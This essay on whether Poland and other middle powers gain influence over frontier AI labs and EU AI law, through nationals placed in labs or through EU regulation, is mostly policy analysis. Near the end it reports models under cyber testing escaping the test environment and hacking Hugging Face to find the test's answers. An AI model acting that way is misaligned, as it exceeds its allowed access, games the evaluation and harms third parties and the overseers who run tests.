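# Can a Country's AI Experts Give It Influence over Leading AI Labs and EU AI Law?

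## The question, and who decides how advanced AI is built and regulated

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies, most of them American, train the most capable general AI models. These leading AI labs employ people from all over the world, so a country that hosts no such lab may still have citizens working in one. Every member state of the European Union also has citizens in the EU institutions that write and enforce AI law. Countries differ in how many citizens they have in these positions, and no government knows for certain how much it benefits from them.

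Poland is the clearest case. Wojciech Zaremba, from the Polish town of Kluczbork, co-founded OpenAI in 2015, according to the University of Warsaw, where he studied. Jakub Pachocki, who had worked on GPT-4, became the company's chief scientist in 2024, as Science in Poland reported in *Polish computer scientist announced as Chief Scientist at OpenAI*. He still held the post in November 2026. Yet Poland has no leading lab of its own, and it has one of the 27 votes in the Council of the EU, where national ministers vote on laws.

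A government could try talent placement, deliberately helping its nationals into posts at AI labs or policy bodies to gain influence there. It could instead concentrate on EU law and on employing its own technical experts. Smaller powers may also be unable to steer AI development by either route. Choosing between these views requires a strict definition of influence as a change in what a lab or legislature does that would not have happened without the country's people or efforts. It also requires some knowledge of who makes the decisions.

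### Inside a lab

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company that builds OpenAI's models and can replace them at any time. This formal authority comes from special voting rights. The Foundation owned only 26% of the shares when the company restructured in October 2025. Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and investors held the rest.

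It is unclear how far the directors would use this authority. After the restructuring, almost the same people sat on both boards, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes them as largely deferring to the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board did fire Altman once, in November 2023, but he returned four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*, presents the episode as a warning about oversight that is weaker in practice than on paper.

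Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's April 2025 policy on severe risks, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results and planned safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides whether to release the model. Stokel-Walker reports that in practice this means Altman or someone he designates. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule them by halting a release, even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

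A chief scientist has a different sort of power, over what the lab tries to build, and these choices shape a product long before any board hears of it. Pachocki (2026) gives two examples in *An Alien Mind*, an essay on the dangers of fast progress. He writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics with more effort, but prefers to spend that effort on automating AI research, including safety research. He also writes that when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the model's chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to train the model to make its reasoning presentable. Researchers could then read the reasoning for signs of bad intent.

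Ordinary employees have fewer means of influence. They may ask for a summary of the test results and report breaches of the policy. They can also organise. A petition for pacing AI development was signed by 394 of them, about 9% of a staff that Palazzolo (2026), in *OpenAI*, put at roughly 4,500.

At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can appoint four of the seven directors. The founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company went public in November 2026, which gives them control of the other three seats. Stokel-Walker found no clear statement in the prospectus of who makes the final decision on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. No foreign government appoints anyone at either company.

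### The lab's home state

A lab's home government has powers over it that no employee has. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report from a Brussels research centre that counts Amazon and Microsoft among its supporters, argues that state control of AI requires both the will and the means. The United States has the means and, according to CERRE, increasingly has the will. Under the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, federal policy moved from leaving AI to the market towards asserting influence over the whole industry, with beating China as the main stated reason.

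American states also have influence. OpenAI needed the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware for its restructuring, and talked with them for almost a year. The memorandum that California's attorney general signed with the company gives its Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to stop a release. An outside official was able to change who could block a release inside a lab because the official had legal authority over the company, and the company badly wanted the official's consent.

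Middle powers, countries that have substantial resources but do not lead in advanced AI, have neither of these advantages over an American lab. CERRE puts Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore in this group and calls such countries structurally constrained, because the private power they face is concentrated and largely foreign. An EU member acting alone is in much the same position, but through the EU it has a say in a law that binds the labs directly.

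### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the sole right to propose most EU laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council then amend the draft, and both must adopt it. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and its later amendment both went through this process.

The Act divides enforcement between the European Commission and national authorities, depending on what is being regulated. The Commission's AI Office alone supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of task. National authorities oversee most products built with AI, especially those in the Act's high-risk class. An advisory body called the AI Board, with one representative per member state, connects the two levels. *Building a centralised national AI authority*, a study by the think tank interface of how Poland is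 applying the Act, describes this arrangement.

Poland's regulator has little to do with OpenAI's models themselves. In its draft law of February 2026, the government planned a new commission as the country's sole market surveillance authority, the body that checks AI products on sale. The finance ministry objected to the expense, and the projected ten-year cost fell from about 448 million złoty to about 278 million. The commission could act against a Polish firm's high-risk hiring tool, even one built on an American model. If the fault lay in the model itself, the commission would have to turn to the AI Office, and interface notes there was no clear guidance on how the two would investigate together.

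The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most large developers show that they meet their duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains what the Act requires of them.

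### Four things that get called influence

People use the word "influence" for outcomes that differ greatly in importance. The least important is early information or access. Nauka w Polsce's *NASK* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Poland became the third country in Europe to receive GPT-5.5 Cyber, an OpenAI model for finding and repairing security flaws that the company gives only to trusted partners. The recipient was CERT Polska, the national team that responds to cyberattacks. Using OpenAI's models, the team helped find six vulnerabilities in MikroTik router software, all since repaired, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI signs AI safety research deal with Poland’s NASK institute*. This benefits the routers' owners, but it does not change how OpenAI trains its models or decides to release them.

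A change in a lab's conduct matters more and is harder to establish. EU law provides a small example. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion from the dangers tracked there, saying that persuasion did not fit the policy's definition of severe harm. The EU's Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess, but California's law on frontier AI does not. In May 2026, OpenAI included the subject again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy both. EU law is very probably the reason. It is less clear how much work followed, since OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and does not yet estimate the severity and probability of that risk, although it does so for the framework's other three categories.

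Changes in legal text are easier to trace because drafts survive. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems until technical standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. According to interface, Parliament's draft report asked for those dates to be fixed deadlines, and the amended Act makes them so. It is much harder to credit a change to one country. Poland made simpler digital rules a priority when it held the Council's rotating presidency in the first half of 2025, and the Commission proposed a simplification package that November. But the Commission had its own reasons, including delays in setting up national authorities that consultations had revealed.

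The last kind of influence is getting an issue onto the agenda so that others discuss it. Pachocki did this in September 2026, when he wrote that no lab had solved the problems of alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He asked for voluntary slowdowns and for governments to make international coordination a top priority. In November he proposed pacing the whole industry using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (2026). Still, Constantin noted in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026) that the first appeal appeared on the same day that OpenAI reported 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Pachocki's September essay never mentions Poland. It is evidence that a chief scientist can start a debate, but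 not evidence for or against Warsaw's influence.

Access to an AI lab can lead to changes in what the lab does. When OpenAI announced its October 2026 agreement with NASK, the state research institute that runs CERT Polska, it wrote that its work with the American and British state AI institutes had already helped it find and fix security flaws in AI agents. Those institutes are government bodies whose own technical staff test advanced models. Access gave them something to report, and OpenAI acted on it. A country can reasonably value access for that reason, provided it has people able to use it.

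### Why presence is not influence

At the signing of the NASK agreement, Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, praised Poland's scientists, "many of whom have helped lead OpenAI's own research", as Stanciuc quotes him. His praise may have been a courtesy to a Polish audience rather than an explanation of why Poland got the deal.

Comparing Poland with countries that have no equivalent of Zaremba or Pachocki at OpenAI can show whether such staff make a difference. South Korea's AI safety institute signed a similar agreement in June 2026, four months before Poland's and after the United States, Britain and Japan, according to VOI's *South Korea Partners with OpenAI, Joins Global AI Security Club*. Within about a month in mid-2026, OpenAI arranged access to its cyber models for Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands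 and the EU's cybersecurity agency. So a country did not need Polish-style representation at OpenAI to get a similar agreement or access to the cyber models. Polish staff could still have helped Poland get them sooner. Spain and Italy, both larger than Poland, are not among the countries given access in that period.

A better test would compare labs as well as countries. Suppose Poland gets earlier access or better terms from OpenAI than from a lab where Poles hold no senior posts. OpenAI could simply be more generous to Europe in general, so we would subtract the difference between how the two labs treat a similar country with few nationals at either. The result is a rough estimate of what the Polish researchers add. The case would be stronger if a country's treatment improved when one of its nationals took a senior post and worsened when that person left.

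Even this would not show that the researchers caused the favourable treatment, because both may have the same cause. Strong teaching in mathematics and computing, for example, may produce both graduates who move to San Francisco and a cyber team at home that any lab would want as a partner. Testing for influence over legislation requires the successive drafts and the positions of the other governments. A draft may move towards a country's position while one of its officials is in the room, but this is weak evidence of influence if most of the other governments wanted the same change.

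An expert can also lose their place at a lab overnight. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, a Polish researcher on its safety team, with immediate effect, Rzeczpospolita reported in *OpenAI wyrzuca Polaka dbającego o bezpieczeństwo. Chodzi o bunt agentów AI* (2026). Korbak and two dismissed colleagues, Wang and Balesni, appealed to the company's own oversight bodies in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

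### Who counts as a country's own

"Polish" can refer to a person's citizenship, schooling or family history, and these often involve different countries. Zaremba was born in Kluczbork, studied in Warsaw and at the École Polytechnique in Paris, and lives in San Francisco, according to Poland Weekly's *Wojciech Zaręba, co-founder of OpenAI* (2025). Pachocki earned a bachelor's degree in Warsaw and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, then held a research post at Harvard, according to Do IT in Poland's *Jakub Pachocki Appointed Chief Scientist at OpenAI*. Both are Warsaw graduates, but it would be about as fair to credit Zaremba's education to Paris and Pachocki's to Pittsburgh.

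Which definition of a country's experts matters depends on how they are supposed to give it influence. Citizenship matters legally because the EU institutions recruit their permanent officials from citizens of member states, and American export rules can treat an engineer differently according to nationality. Place of training matters for personal ties, since people tend to help and hire those they studied with, and a government can affect where people train by funding universities. Descent creates no legal tie and often no personal one. An American engineer with grandparents from Kraków may feel warmly towards Poland and still know nobody in its ministries, so a count that includes such people will overstate how many experts the country can draw on.

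## The case for placing nationals in AI labs and EU bodies

People argue for talent placement with two different aims. Some want AI to be safer for everyone and see a country's citizens as a pool of recruits. Others, mostly governments, want their own country to do better. Both recommend much the same measures, such as career advice and help with applications, but their arguments depend on different assumptions.

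### What AI Safety Poland proposes

Two members of Poland's effective altruism community started AI Safety Poland, a group of unpaid volunteers, in 2025. (Effective altruists try to work out where their money and careers will do the most good.) In an update on its work in early 2026, the group says it hopes to reduce the risk from AI by finding talented people, convincing them that this risk is high and neglected, and helping them move into AI safety or governance (AI Safety Poland, 2026). It leaves most of the training to existing international programmes because it cannot yet run its own.

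The organisers admit that nothing in this plan is specific to Poland. They call it "the right starting point" and are still looking for ways Poland's position might give them extra leverage. They have three candidates: closeness to EU policy-making, a strong pool of technical talent, and a network across Central and Eastern Europe. They invite readers to suggest others, and do not claim that any of the three has changed a decision yet.

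The talent pool looks like the best of these reasons, since every other EU member is also close to EU policy-making and the organisers do not explain what the regional network would do. Szulc (2025), who directs the effective altruism organisation that helped set up the group, gives Poland's depth in science and engineering as a reason for backing the group. Another organiser began recruiting at the University of Warsaw because so many of OpenAI's early employees had studied there, according to Manifund's *Reach the university that trained close to 20% of OpenAI early employees*.

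AI Safety Poland regards career advising as its most effective tool, because "it directly converts talent into AI safety capacity". Szulc gives the example of Patryk Wielopolski, who has a doctorate in AI and was already reading about AI safety when he found the group's website and booked a call with Jakub Kryś, a Polish researcher in London. Kryś helped him see what he already knew and what he still had to learn. Wielopolski then attended a training course, became one of the group's organisers, and by early 2026 was a research manager at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Szulc does not credit the group with his later career. Wielopolski was already interested in the field, so the call may have saved him time without changing where he ended up.

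AI Safety Poland also says on its website that it wants more people doing technical safety work in Poland. This aim is somewhat in tension with career advice that sends people into international programmes, since many of them will take jobs abroad. The organisers could reply that emigrants remain useful. Kryś advises Poles from London, and Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI later dismissed, gave one of the group's online talks. In February 2026, eight months before its agreement with OpenAI, NASK co-hosted a meetup with the group.

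Organisers in other countries make similar arguments. In *A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination*, an organiser in Zurich argues that Europe needs national AI safety organisations because each country has its own politics and economy. A national group can run courses in the local language and introduce politicians to researchers. AI Safety Bulgaria began in 2024 with a few volunteers running courses and later built a group that meets in Sofia. In France, students from four elite colleges started the organisation that later produced CeSIA, a national AI safety centre. Organisers can make this argument without any view about what is good for Bulgaria or France, because they are using nationality only as a convenient way to organise people.

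### Why aim at EU posts, and why go early

Personal fit is one reason for Europeans to seek EU posts. A Polish citizen will find it hard to get an influential AI policy job in Washington, or to become an American. In Brussels, Polish citizenship is an advantage. A vacancy notice reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Office is hiring* required EU citizenship, a thorough command of one EU language and a satisfactory command of a second, so an American could not apply, however well qualified. But some 450 million people are EU citizens, so this advantage gives Poland no edge over other member states.

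Advocates also used to point out that few others were doing this work. At the start of 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft, about five people from the effective altruism community worked full time on EU AI governance, so one more could plausibly have made a large difference. The field has since grown. Talos Network runs a European fellowship that trains people in AI policy and places the best of them in think tanks and public bodies for six months. According to the network's *Support Talos AI Policy Placements*, 58 of its 83 alumni had moved into AI policy and safety work by 2025, some of them outside the EU institutions.

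Experienced people are still scarce. Gergő Gáspár, who had earlier founded the Hungarian AI safety group, wrote in *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels* that both the AI safety community and the AI Office were short of senior talent, and proposed courses to bring in professionals from other fields. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that in late 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued that the AI Office needed at least 200 people in its compliance and safety units alone, more than the 160 expected for the whole office. The case for adding people is therefore stronger for a mid-career engineer than for a new graduate.

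The argument for going early is that standing in Brussels takes years to earn. Working on one law brings people contacts and a reputation that they can use on the next. Many people with influence over AI policy earned their standing on earlier privacy or cybersecurity laws. If people who worry about severe risks from AI stay away, those who worry less will have the standing when the important decisions are made. *Current paths to impact in EU AI policy* (2024) therefore advises newcomers to make getting into the Brussels "bubble" a priority. The risk to the individual is fairly low, since EU staff often move between subjects and can use the same experience elsewhere.

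This route is less promising for someone starting now who expects AI to advance quickly. Szulc mentions a Polish volunteer who took about two and a half years to go from first online contact to a job in the effective altruism movement. A senior post would take far longer. Pachocki has warned that AI could begin to accelerate its own development as early as 2027, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Polish scientist at OpenAI proposes limit to development of AI* (2026). If he is right, a student recruited today may gain standing only after the most important decisions have been made. Those who entered in 2022 are better placed, since they had about four years to earn standing before enforcement began.

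### What governments want from their people abroad

Ireland has published an unusually explicit argument for placing nationals in EU jobs to gain a national advantage, though it does not focus on AI. *A Career for EU*, a strategy the Irish Department of Foreign Affairs launched in 2021, says that Irish staff in the EU institutions can help to shape policies "that work for Ireland". These staff know the country's priorities, and the Irish government can call them. They can also warn it early about a law that might affect Ireland.

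The department promised training for Irish applicants and a new career stream for EU specialists in the home civil service. It also planned to pay for 50 seconded national experts a year, up from 24. These are civil servants whom a government lends to an EU institution but still employs. Byrne said in his speech launching the strategy, *Minister Byrne remarks*, that the scheme was meant to put the experts in "positions of strategic importance to Ireland".

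Five years later Byrne, the minister for European affairs, said an Irish perspective would be better heard with more Irish people in these jobs. The Irish government's *Ireland on track to be appropriately represented in EU within 12 months* (2026) reports that the number of Irish nationals in the Commission's entry and middle grades rose from about 30 in 2022 to 43 at the end of 2025. It does not name a decision that changed as a result.

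Polish governments have shown more interest in bringing expertise home. In January 2024 the founders of PL/AI, a council advising the digital ministry, wrote in Euronews' *AI revolution is about to ring in the next chapter* (2024) that they wanted to use what Polish engineers had learned around the world in a national plan for economic development. The Polish government's *Future Council* describes another advisory body, to which Prime Minister Donald Tusk appointed 19 people from science and business in February 2026. These councils advise the government but don't give it a say in what Poles do at OpenAI.

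### The argument as a chain of five claims

Advocates rarely set out everything that has to be true for placement to produce influence. Put together, their argument needs five claims:

1. Enough nationals reach posts that matter.
2. People in those posts can change decisions.
3. They want what their country, or the advocates who helped them, want.
4. Nobody stops them.
5. The same result would not have come about anyway.

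Getting people into the field is much easier than getting them into influential posts. Talos Network counts jobs at think tanks among its successes, although think-tank researchers have no power to demand documents from OpenAI. By 2030, it aims to have graduated more than 400 fellows and moved more than 200 people into AI policy careers, but it hopes for only ten or more in highly significant roles, or about one for every 40 graduates.

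A post is useful only if its holder can affect what happens. AI Office jobs look promising because, according to a recruitment notice, staff deal directly with the developers of the most advanced models and exercise the Office's enforcement powers (EU AI Office, 2026). But those powers belong to the institution, and a new recruit may draft a request for documents without having any part in deciding what to do about the answer.

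An expert with real power may use it for purposes other than advancing their country's interests. For example, Pachocki's proposal to pace the whole industry would benefit Poland only in the way it would benefit every other country.

An employer or a government can also remove people or restrict what they can do. Geekweek Interia's *Wielki spór w OpenAI* reports that Korbak and the two safety researchers dismissed with him say OpenAI retaliated against them for raising concerns, which the company denies. Talos has faced a milder obstacle because most of its money came from one American donor. It says some European institutions have rules or internal hurdles that prevent them from taking staff funded this way.

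A placed official may persuade the AI Office to investigate a dangerous model, but the placement changes nothing if the person who would otherwise have had the job would have done the same.

To use invented numbers, if each of the five claims in the chain had a 50% chance of holding for any one person, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Advocates can fairly answer that they are placing many people and need only a few successes. If 50 people each had an independent 3% chance, the probability of at least one success would be about 80%.

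But people from the same country can all fail for the same reason. A new American rule on foreign staff, for example, could shut every Pole out of a lab's most sensitive work. The probability that at least one of 50 people succeeds is 80% if each has a separate even chance of being blocked, but about 48% if there is an even chance that one event blocks them all. Placing more people hardly reduces this risk, but spreading them across several labs and institutions helps, as long as no single decision can affect them all.

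### How the aim changes the argument

The claim about what people want is less of a problem for an organisation that wants safer AI for everyone, because it can look directly for recruits who care about safety. These recruits do not have to put Poland first, so their loyalties need not conflict with their duties to the EU or to a lab whose managers also say they want safe AI. The organisation still has to decide what safety requires, and people disagree about this even in Poland's small AI safety community. According to Manifund, the organiser of the Warsaw recruitment project complains that AI Safety Poland is too timid about extinction risk.

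It is harder to show that a placement made a difference when the aim is global. If an Irish official takes a Commission job that would otherwise have gone to a Dane, Dublin gains a contact that the Dane probably would not have provided. But if a safety-minded Pole takes the job, the Dane may have been just as safety-minded. A commenter on Talos's fundraising appeal asked whether its fellows reduce extreme risks from AI more than the people who would otherwise have been hired. The appeal does not answer this. Talos's best reply would be that senior staff are scarce, because if a post would otherwise have stayed empty, there is no other candidate to compare the fellow with.

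National programmes have a different weakness. When the number of EU posts is fixed, one more Irish official means one fewer from another country. In 2021 Ireland had 50 people in the Commission's lower policy grades, compared with the 69 that geographical balance implied, and Byrne said that many other member states faced the same problem. He wanted recruitment competitions reserved for nationals of countries with far too few staff. If all 27 governments ran equally good placement programmes, most of the national advantage would cancel out. The safety benefits need not cancel out, because experts from different countries can find different flaws in a model's safeguards.

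### Whether nationals abroad serve their country

The claim that nationals abroad want what their country wants is the easiest of the five to attack, at least for a government seeking national advantage. They have their own views, work for employers who expect loyalty, and are not agents of their state. Byrne accepts this for the EU institutions. In his foreword to the Irish strategy, he says he wants as many Irish voices as possible influencing European decisions, but adds that Irish officials should work for the EU as a whole and not for any one member state.

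The treatment of Chinese researchers in the United States shows the danger of inferring allegiance from nationality. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, American prosecutors brought a series of high-profile cases against them, many of which collapsed on further investigation. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they had felt racially profiled by the US government. Poland is an American ally, and its researchers do not face the same suspicion. But if a government boasted of having its own people inside American labs, the labs would have a reason to keep them away from important work, and more so if those people did serve that government.

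Advocates can reply that shared contacts, language and trust are enough without agents. The Irish strategy mostly describes ties of this kind. A Commission official who knows Ireland can see that a planned rule will cause trouble there and tell a former colleague in Dublin, without having to favour Ireland when drafting the rule. The Irish government then has more time to prepare its case for the other governments in the Council. Talos relies on something similar among its alumni, who meet regularly to share unwritten knowledge and build trust across institutions.

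The reply is much more convincing for EU bodies than for AI labs. Poland has a vote in the Council, so its ministers can act on early information about an EU law. It has no vote at OpenAI, and a lab's most useful information is usually confidential, so employees cannot pass it on. A Polish researcher there can still introduce a team from Warsaw or explain published work. That may bring Poland better access, which is the least important kind of influence.

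Of the staff in EU institutions, seconded national experts come closest to serving their own state, because their government still pays them and expects them back. But the Irish government says they cannot make up for a lack of permanent Irish officials, and it values them partly for the knowledge of the EU they bring home.

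## The case for relying on EU law and state expertise instead

OpenAI can ignore a Polish researcher's advice, but it cannot ignore the Commission if it wants to sell its models in the EU. For this reason, some people would rather rely on law than on placing experts in labs. They think a government gains influence over a lab through a market the lab wants, legal powers over what it sells there, and public staff with enough technical knowledge to use those powers. In their view, having a few citizens at labs in San Francisco adds little.

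### Why insiders may be outweighed

Doubts about relying on insiders at AI labs predate ChatGPT. *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?*, an early 2022 post on a forum for effective altruists, lists them among the reasons to work on EU policy, though its author collects arguments on both sides and disagrees with some of them. It cites DeepMind's recent failed attempt to become independent of its owner, Google, and the departure of key safety staff from OpenAI after the company made a deal with Microsoft, though the author did not know why they left.

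The post also points to racing among companies and between the United States and China. Suppose an employee convinces the managers that a model needs three more months of testing. The managers still have a reason to refuse, because the lab loses customers if rivals release their models in the meantime. A law that requires the same testing of every lab removes much of that reason. It also covers labs where nobody sympathetic works. In 2022, effective altruists had no contacts in dozens of projects aiming at human-level AI.

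The two examples are weak evidence, though. They concern who owns and finances a lab, where investors have the most at stake, so they show little about technical choices such as OpenAI's decision to hide o1-preview's chain of thought.

### How EU rules spread beyond the EU

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules to the rest of the world without treaties or threats. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) distinguishes the de facto effect, in which companies apply EU rules everywhere, from the de jure effect, in which other governments copy them.

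The company form begins when the EU sets a stricter rule than other markets do. A global company must then comply or stop selling in the EU. If it stays, it can make a separate version for Europe or use the European version everywhere. It will choose a single version when running two costs more than it saves. Microsoft, for example, extended its compliance with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, to its users worldwide, according to *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories*, another forum post from 2022.

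That post explains Bradford's five conditions for this to happen. The EU must want to regulate, and it must have the skill and authority to do so. Its market must be large enough that companies will pay to stay in it. The companies or users concerned must be unable to escape the rule by moving elsewhere ("inelasticity"). A separate European version must be difficult or expensive to make ("non-divisibility").

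Governments often copy EU rules after companies adopt them. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) gives the example of a Guatemalan company that exports AI products to Europe. Having paid to comply with EU rules, the company will probably lobby its own government to impose them on its competitors at home. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the money already spent on compliance then makes it harder for new companies to enter the market.

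Governments also copy EU laws without being lobbied. *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes* suggests that busy officials with little expertise may prefer a text that others have already tried, and can blame the EU if it fails. This kind of copying requires a respected law and a reason to adopt it. In the case of the GDPR, countries wanted data to keep flowing to and from Europe, and both California and Brazil passed privacy laws that drew on it.

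### Whether the AI Act meets the conditions

Before the Act passed, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively forecast that both forms were likely for parts of it. They thought the company form especially likely among large American firms with high-risk systems. Nobody can test that part of the forecast until the high-risk duties apply.

Researchers disagree most about non-divisibility. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) sets out both sides. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard, argued in April 2026 that AI differs from privacy. In his view, companies rebuilt their data systems to meet the GDPR and then had no reason to keep a weaker system for other countries, but an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full risk assessments, which costs little. Iradukunda argued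 in 2025 that the Code of Practice's safety measures apply to the model itself, so signatories would find it expensive to make a different model for each market.

Christoph makes an exception for the most advanced models, because reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model. Both sides therefore accept that a rule spreads if it changes how a lab trains or safeguards a model, but they disagree about how many EU rules do that. Mia Hoffman of Georgetown University told TechTarget that the same models will probably be released in Europe and America, so Americans will get the protections too.

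Companies offer different versions of a product in different regions when doing so is cheap. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) tested 525 popular websites from different countries and found that 28% showed cookie banners everywhere, while many others showed them mainly in the EU. Visits from Germany and Spain led to about half as many connections to trackers as visits from outside the EU. So even EU privacy law, the standard example of the Brussels effect, often protects only Europeans.

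By August 2026 the AI Act had begun to change what labs publish and build. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that Anthropic will watermark text generated by future Claude models to comply, and that OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data. People outside Europe can also read those summaries.

The evidence that the EU AI Act influences non-EU companies in general is weaker than headlines suggest. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports Thomson Reuters Foundation data on 2,973 companies. Only 13% had a formal AI governance framework, 53% of those cited the Act, and 47% of the companies citing it had their headquarters outside the EU. That is about 96 non-EU companies, or 3% of the sample. Many of them presumably sell in Europe and have to comply there anyway, and citing the Act in a company report doesn't show that a company changed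 its conduct.

Other governments have copied little of what the EU requires of model developers. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. Outside the EU, they found no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. South Korea comes closest, with a binding law on risk assessment, but it sets its threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training, ten times the threshold for the EU's strictest rules, and adds two further conditions. Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria have drafted demanding duties for developers but enacted none of them.

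One explanation is that governments now want their own AI. Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, notes that many want control over their data and models trained on their own languages and cultures. Crum thinks the Act is too procedural and open-ended to serve as a finished template, and expects regulators to borrow from one another instead. Some also doubt that poorer countries should copy it. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, cite critics who say that EU rules fit badly where social norms, economies and enforcement capacity are different.

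The lack of EU-style laws elsewhere matters less for leading AI labs than it would for most industries, because there are only a few such labs and they want European customers. If the AI Office makes OpenAI fix a model sold worldwide, Koreans get the safer model without a Korean law.

### Public staff who can test models

The Commission can order a developer to reduce a model's risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Before it does, someone has to judge whether the developer's tests were any good. Soder and Prović conclude in *From Code to Compliance* (2025) that the Code of Practice will succeed only if the EU has the political will and institutional capacity to enforce it.

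*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that the legal text is already mostly adequate but that the AI Office needs to be able to test models for offensive cyber abilities itself rather than rely on developers' assurances. The EU's cybersecurity agency had to spend weeks petitioning Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, a model that could threaten the systems the agency protects.

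Most governments have put AI expertise and enforcement powers in separate bodies. Schwab and colleagues counted 31 public bodies created specifically for AI and found that only four had enforcement powers, including the AI Office and a body proposed in a Kenyan bill that has not passed. None of the safety or evaluation institutes they identified can enforce anything. A state AI institute that finds a dangerous flaw may therefore have to rely on the lab to fix it voluntarily, while a regulator with the power to demand a fix may not know about the flaw.

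A shared format for test reports would help regulators make better use of scarce experts. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (2026), Christoph proposes that every developer report its tests in the same format, giving the version tested, the testers' access and methods, and the dangers they looked for. A regulator in Tokyo could then use a report written for Brussels. If one European report cost less than five national ones, labs would have a reason to use it everywhere, and even documentation rules might spread. But a common format would not increase the number of qualified evaluators, which Christoph acknowledges is small.

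The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, goes further in *AI Preparedness*, which recommends hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay and says all its other proposals depend on this. Those proposals include public funding for basic safety science and for research on making models harder to misuse. CFG also wants a "CERN for AI", a jointly governed institution with enough computing power to train advanced models. CFG's evaluators chose 20 proposals from more than 40 by scoring them against five scenarios for AI progress, so the list reflects their judgement and not the results of trying these policies.

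### The Uppsala argument for a multinational partnership

In August 2026 Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and Andersson Lipcsey argued for building AI models as well as testing them. *Access is Not Safety* separates dependency from safety, two problems that governments tend to confuse. Dependency means that a foreign company or government can withdraw a model that Europe needs, as Washington did with Mythos for almost three weeks in June. Safety means that people can control what the model does, which guaranteed access would not ensure.

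In their main example, from July, models that OpenAI was testing for cyber ability broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. A European agency with unlimited access to those models would have had no say in how OpenAI trained them or secured the test. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that safety depends on such decisions, including which behaviour a developer rewards in training and how fast it proceeds.

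Sweden cannot build a leading model alone. Adopting foreign systems would make it dependent on them, but limiting their use could leave it behind economically and militarily. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose that several mid-sized economies pool computing power, energy, data and researchers to train their own models. Sweden could contribute low-carbon electricity and research talent, and other members could provide more chips or specialised data. A small group would start the project, and others could join later.

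Until recently, a training run of this size needed a huge number of chips in one place, with more power than any single European site can supply. Distributed training lets data centres in several countries work on the same run, but it does not provide more chips, and nobody has yet demonstrated the newer techniques at the scale of the largest models. Europe has about a tenth as much AI computing power in operation as the United States, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey expect a large gap to remain through 2030.

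The cost would also be high. CFG projects that the largest training runs will cost over a billion dollars by 2027 if costs keep growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the computing cluster typically costs about ten times as much as the run, so one competitive cluster would cost more than ten billion dollars. The paper proposes a partnership led by the United States instead. This could ease the shortage of chips, but it would leave Europe dependent on Washington.

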